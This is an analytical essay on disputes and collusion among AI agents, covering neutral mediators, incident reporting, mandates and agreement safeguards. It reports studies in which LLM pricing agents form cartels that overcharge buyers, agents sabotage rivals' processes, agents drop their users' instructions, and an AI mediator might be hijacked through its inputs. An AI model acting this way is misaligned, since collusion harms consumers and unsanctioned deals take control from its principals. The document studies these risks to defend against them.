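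Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, objects to the idea itself because he fears that training agents to watch each other will teach them bad norms and lead towards an automated surveillance state. He would rather give them examples of friendly cooperation to learn from. His concern has some force on a shared server, where the agents began by assuming the others were saboteurs, and an agent trained to look for misconduct might reach that conclusion even sooner. But an agent that can call a person also has an alternative to fighting back. A developer could use both approaches, and could compare them by giving only some groups of warring agents a hotline and seeing which groups stop fighting first.

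### Why a neutral party can help

A hotline to a third party can work when a direct line cannot. The United States and Iran broke off relations in 1980, and Switzerland has carried messages between them ever since. After an American strike killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, Washington used the Swiss channel within hours to urge Iran not to escalate. The two governments had to trust the Swiss to pass the message on faithfully, but not each other.

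A neutral party can also check a claim that can't be trusted when it comes from an enemy. In the earlier example based on Payne's games, a player's opponent could give each escalation only a one-in-three chance of being an accident. Suppose a neutral monitor reads the player's logs and classifies 95 percent of cases correctly. When the monitor reports an accident, the chance that it was one rises to about 90 percent. The opponent doesn't need to see the logs, which might reveal weaknesses it could attack.

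On the cluster, a neutral administrator can solve the problem of who disarms first. If A gives up its permission to kill processes first, B can attack before giving up its own. The administrator can withdraw both permissions with one command. This also removes the advantage of striking first, which can otherwise rule out any deal.

The neutral party has to stay neutral, and both sides have to believe it is. An administrator who works for B's principal will not reassure A. If the neutral party is an AI system, A or B can try to take it over through the messages it reads, and whoever succeeds controls what the other side believes. Rival states will struggle to find an inspector who has the technical skill to examine their military software and whom neither side suspects of spying.

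American pilots confide their mistakes to a third party. They were reluctant to report them to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. Since 1976 they have been able to report to NASA, which has no power over them and removes their names. The FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports promptly.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes a draft proposal from a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, for a shared body that would collect reports on AI agents. The coalition cites the NASA system as its model. Members would report any case where an agent accessed other people's systems without authorisation, even if the agent believed it was in a simulation, and would preserve its prompts, permissions and actions as evidence. They would warn affected organisations as soon as possible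 and send the body a confidential report within four business days.

The draft lacks the protection that made pilots willing to talk. A company that admits its agent broke into a rival's servers would not be formally protected from the consequences. The coalition hopes that the security industry's habit of sharing information about threats will be enough. But companies mostly share information about attacks by outsiders, and they have less reason to volunteer that their own agent was the attacker.

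## When agents make peace at their users' expense

Hotlines, pauses and neutral parties help agents stop fighting, but a channel that agents can use to make peace also lets them agree to things their principals would reject.

Some of these deals are collusion. Hammond and colleagues distinguish collusion from conflict and miscoordination because the agents cooperate where people want them to compete. A monitor that counted only hostile acts would record a price cartel as a success.

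### The pricing game

Anthropic tested this in its August 2026 study, in experiments where three to eight agents competed as sellers in a Bertrand game, in which firms set prices and buyers favour the cheapest. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In round 1, one agent warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

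Suppose four sellers each pay 10 per unit for a product, and each round 100 buyers buy one unit each from the cheapest seller. In a price war, the price falls almost to 10 and the sellers earn almost nothing. If all four charge 14, each sells 25 units and earns 100 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 earns 399 in one round, but almost nothing afterwards if the others start a price war. Charging 14 for four rounds would earn it 400. The truce benefits the sellers, but the buyers together pay almost 400 more per round than they would in a price war.

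Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic describes this as collusion, but matching prices are weak evidence of it, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price in a price war. Anthropic does not report how far the matched prices were above cost.

### Why closing the channel is not enough

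Sellers can collude without exchanging messages because they can learn from each other's price changes. If B cuts its price and A matches the cut in the next round, B learns that undercutting gains it little. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which pairs of GPT-4 sellers saw each other's prices but could not write to each other. Over 300 rounds, they reached prices above the competitive level. The researchers also reset some games to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes to itself with text about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more. Fear of retaliation kept the sellers from undercutting each other, so buyers paid higher prices.

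Silent collusion can be fragile, however. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested sellers running DeepSeek-R1. Two sellers with long-term goals charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. The markup was 36 percent with three sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. With two sellers, the markup fell from 22 percent to 10 percent when one had only immediate profit as its goal, and to 7 percent when one had less market data. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller model followed the large one's price.

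Messages make collusion easier. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five AI sellers and five AI buyers traded for 30 rounds. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that the sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced collusion, but the sellers colluded sooner and at higher levels when an authority figure pressed them for more profit. Closing private channels between sellers therefore makes sense, but they can still respond to each other's prices.

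Hiding the prices as well would help. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) changed one feature of their pricing agents at a time. Prices fell most when the agents could not see the rival's price or saw a summary instead of the full price history, although results varied widely between runs. But a shop has to show its prices to buyers, so a rival can see them too. Even without seeing its rival's prices, an agent sometimes learned from its own sales how to price just below a rival that kept its price high.

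Garra tested remedies that leave the prices visible. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices but did not remove the markup. Charging the sellers expected damages that grew with the overcharge brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a new competitor lowered them further. Garra notes that in an economic model by Joseph Harrington, damages of this kind lower the price a cartel settles on, whereas a fixed fine does not change it.

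Sellers have little legitimate need to negotiate with each other, so banning private messages between them does little harm. On Anthropic's shared server, a similar ban would have blocked the apologies and truces. An administrator who wants agents to make peace has to leave them some way to communicate and decide what they may agree to.

### Who may authorise a truce

A cartel usually benefits the sellers' owners, although it may expose them to prosecution. On the shared server, some users lost out because their agents lost the performance contest and then dropped the users' instructions. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that the truce worked but the users' delegation to their agents failed. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call a deal between organisations an "unsanctioned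 transaction" if an agent makes it without its principal's authority.

Agents can also abandon their orders when there is no dispute to settle. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) cites the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face attack as an example. Agents with separate tasks read notes that others had left, joined collective projects and stopped doing their own work. Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that developers should train agents to leave their users in charge of agreements and commitments.

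A lawyer can negotiate a settlement, but the client decides whether to accept it and may tell the lawyer in advance which terms are acceptable. Principals could similarly give their AI agents a mandate. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines a mandate as a record of what an agent may do for its principal, including its goals, scope, duration and tolerance for risk. The principal creates the mandate and can revoke it.

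OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has a similar rule. The user and the assistant agree on which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend and when it must stop for approval. The assistant may not exceed these limits even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. The same limits apply to any agents it delegates work to.

### One dispute under three rules

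Suppose A's team has told it to replace a Python program with a Rust version by Monday, and B's team has told it to replace the same program with a Go version. Only one version can be live. On Friday evening, A and B start shutting down each other's work.

If the agents are free to settle the dispute themselves, they might run a speed test, and B might stop work when Rust wins. On Monday, B's team finds that it has no Go version. The team wanted Go because none of its engineers can maintain Rust code, which the agents did not consider when they compared speed. The team then starts a new agent with the same instructions. The new agent has not agreed to the settlement, so the fight can begin again.

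If the agents may only pause and call a human, both stop all work, leave the Python version live and alert their teams. Neither team loses its project, but both may miss the deadline. The pause also depends on both agents following the rule, because B wins if it keeps working while A waits.

When each agent has a mandate, its team has decided in advance that it may delay the launch by up to three days and work on a separate copy, but may not abandon the project. The agents quickly agree to finish both versions on separate copies and let the teams choose between them.

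| Rule | Speed | What the principals may lose | Chance of renewed fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle freely | Minutes | A whole project | High once the losing team finds out |
| Pause and call a human | The fight stops in minutes, but the dispute lasts until someone answers | Working time | Low if both agents wait |
| Settle within a mandate | Minutes, if the mandates allow a common solution | Only what each team agreed to risk | Low until the mandate expires |

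Which rule causes the smallest loss depends on how soon someone answers. Suppose B's team would lose 30 if the Go version were dropped, A's team would lose 5 if the Rust version were dropped, and agents settling freely are equally likely to drop either. The teams would drop the Rust version. Together, the teams lose 1 an hour during a complete pause and 0.2 an hour while work continues on separate copies. The mandates cover 70 percent of disputes, and the agents pause and call a human in the rest. The table shows the teams' combined average loss.

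| Rule | Someone answers after 2 hours | Someone answers after 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Settle freely | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Pause and call a human | 7.0 | 65.0 |
| Settle within a mandate | 5.9 | 31.4 |

With these invented figures, the mandate leads to the smallest loss unless the teams take more than about 28 hours to answer. With longer waits, settling freely leads to a smaller loss, if the losing team doesn't restart the fight. If the mandates covered every dispute, the loss after 60 hours would fall from 31.4 to 17, slightly less than the loss from settling freely.

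### The case for letting agents settle

As the example shows, waiting for a person can be worse than a bad settlement. Anthropic's guidance for Claude lists checking in more than necessary as a fault. It also states that abandoning a task midway can do more harm than finishing it or never starting. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both the old and new versions unusable.

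However, an agent can stop attacking even if it has no authority to settle the dispute. Nobody told A to kill B's processes, so A needs no permission to stop. It needs permission only to give up its assigned task. The distinction is less clear for a military system or other agent ordered to defend something, because lowering its defences may be a serious concession.

People may also be unreachable. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) found no general protocol for agents to call on people across institutions. The agent hotlines described earlier receive reports of misconduct, but the people who read those reports have no authority to settle a dispute between two teams. Principals can reduce the problem by naming a deputy and choosing a default, such as keeping the old version live.

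OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything. This is a good argument for giving agents broad mandates on minor matters, such as who uses a machine first, but not for letting them give up a project without asking.

### The case against

The main objection is that the agents have no authority to settle. B's team asked for a Go version, and B cannot know what the team would accept instead. Someone who favors letting agents settle freely could reply that every order leaves gaps. "Move the program to Go" does not cover what B should do if another team objects, and a sensible employee would rather give way than sabotage a colleague. But that employee would also tell the boss before abandoning the project.

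Agents may also agree to terms that harm someone else. For example, A and B could keep both versions running by taking memory from a third team's service. Written terms would make this easier to notice, and B's team might reject such a deal. But asking principals for approval will not stop a cartel if the principals profit from it. Reid and colleagues observe that collusion usually benefits the organisations that run the agents and harms consumers. A regulator or the marketplace operator therefore has to watch for it.

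Accountability is also difficult, because each team can blame the other's agent for a bad agreement. One answer is to hold principals responsible for whatever their agents agree to within their mandates, and to treat anything beyond those mandates as void. Voiding an agreement would hurt a counterpart that had acted on it in good faith, so agents need a way to check each other's mandates before they rely on a promise.

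### Safeguards for agreements between agents

An agent should check its mandate again just before it commits. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during negotiations. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking the mandate at the moment of commitment. It also describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records a user's permission as a signed mandate tied to the details of a transaction. B could attach a similar signed mandate to a truce offer.

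If B revealed its whole mandate, A could demand the most that B was allowed to concede. Instead, the administrator could run a program that tells A only whether B may accept a particular offer. The program should check only offers that would bind A, because otherwise A could find B's limit by submitting one offer after another.

People also need to be able to read what the agents have agreed. Reid and colleagues warn that two organisations may understand words such as "deadline" and "authorised" differently, even on a shared form, and recommend that both agents restate the terms before committing. If A writes that B will abandon the Go version, but B writes that it will pause until Monday, the teams can catch the misunderstanding before either agent acts on it.

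Both principals should be able to read a shared log of the negotiations. Reid and colleagues propose that each organisation sign the record of its own agents' actions, and that the log reveal any later changes. A signed record can still be false, but B's team could at least see what its agent conceded and what it received in return.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* points out that no single firm's records can show whether sellers are colluding, so a shared log is also useful in markets. However, the agents that Bichler and colleagues tested charged more when they could see detailed histories of their rivals' prices. The marketplace operator or a regulator should therefore hold the combined log, because sellers could use it to keep prices high.

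Agreements should expire so that a mistake does not bind the principals forever. OpenAI's rules require every grant of autonomy to have a time limit, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new one. Setting an end date for a truce needs more care, because the agents in Chupilkin's games always went to war when they knew in advance which round was the last. When a truce expires, A and B should stay paused and ask their teams whether to renew it.

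Principals also need time to reverse a bad agreement. Reid and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before a deal takes effect, since one organisation cannot undo it alone once the other has shipped goods or hired subcontractors. On the server, B could stop work on the Go version but keep the code, and give its team until noon on Monday to object. A can rely less on B's promise while B's team can still cancel it, so A should keep its backups and its own access to the server until the deadline.
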